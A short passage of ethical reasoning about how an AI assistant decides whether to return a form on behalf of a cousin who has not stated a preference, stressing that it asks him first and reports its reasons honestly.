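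The assistant can describe both futures to the cousin, admit that he would probably be glad of either, and ask him to choose. He may make up his preference on the spot, but he will have formed it himself, rather than the assistant forming it for him. If he never replies, the assistant still has to decide by the end of June whether to return the form. It could reasonably return it, because the cold and lost sleep will be bad while they last and he can volunteer later. It could also reasonably leave the form alone if towns would flood without recruits. These reasons concern his welfare or other people's, and he could dispute them. If he asks in July why the assistant acted as it did, it can give him those reasons, but it can't truthfully tell him that it did what he wanted.
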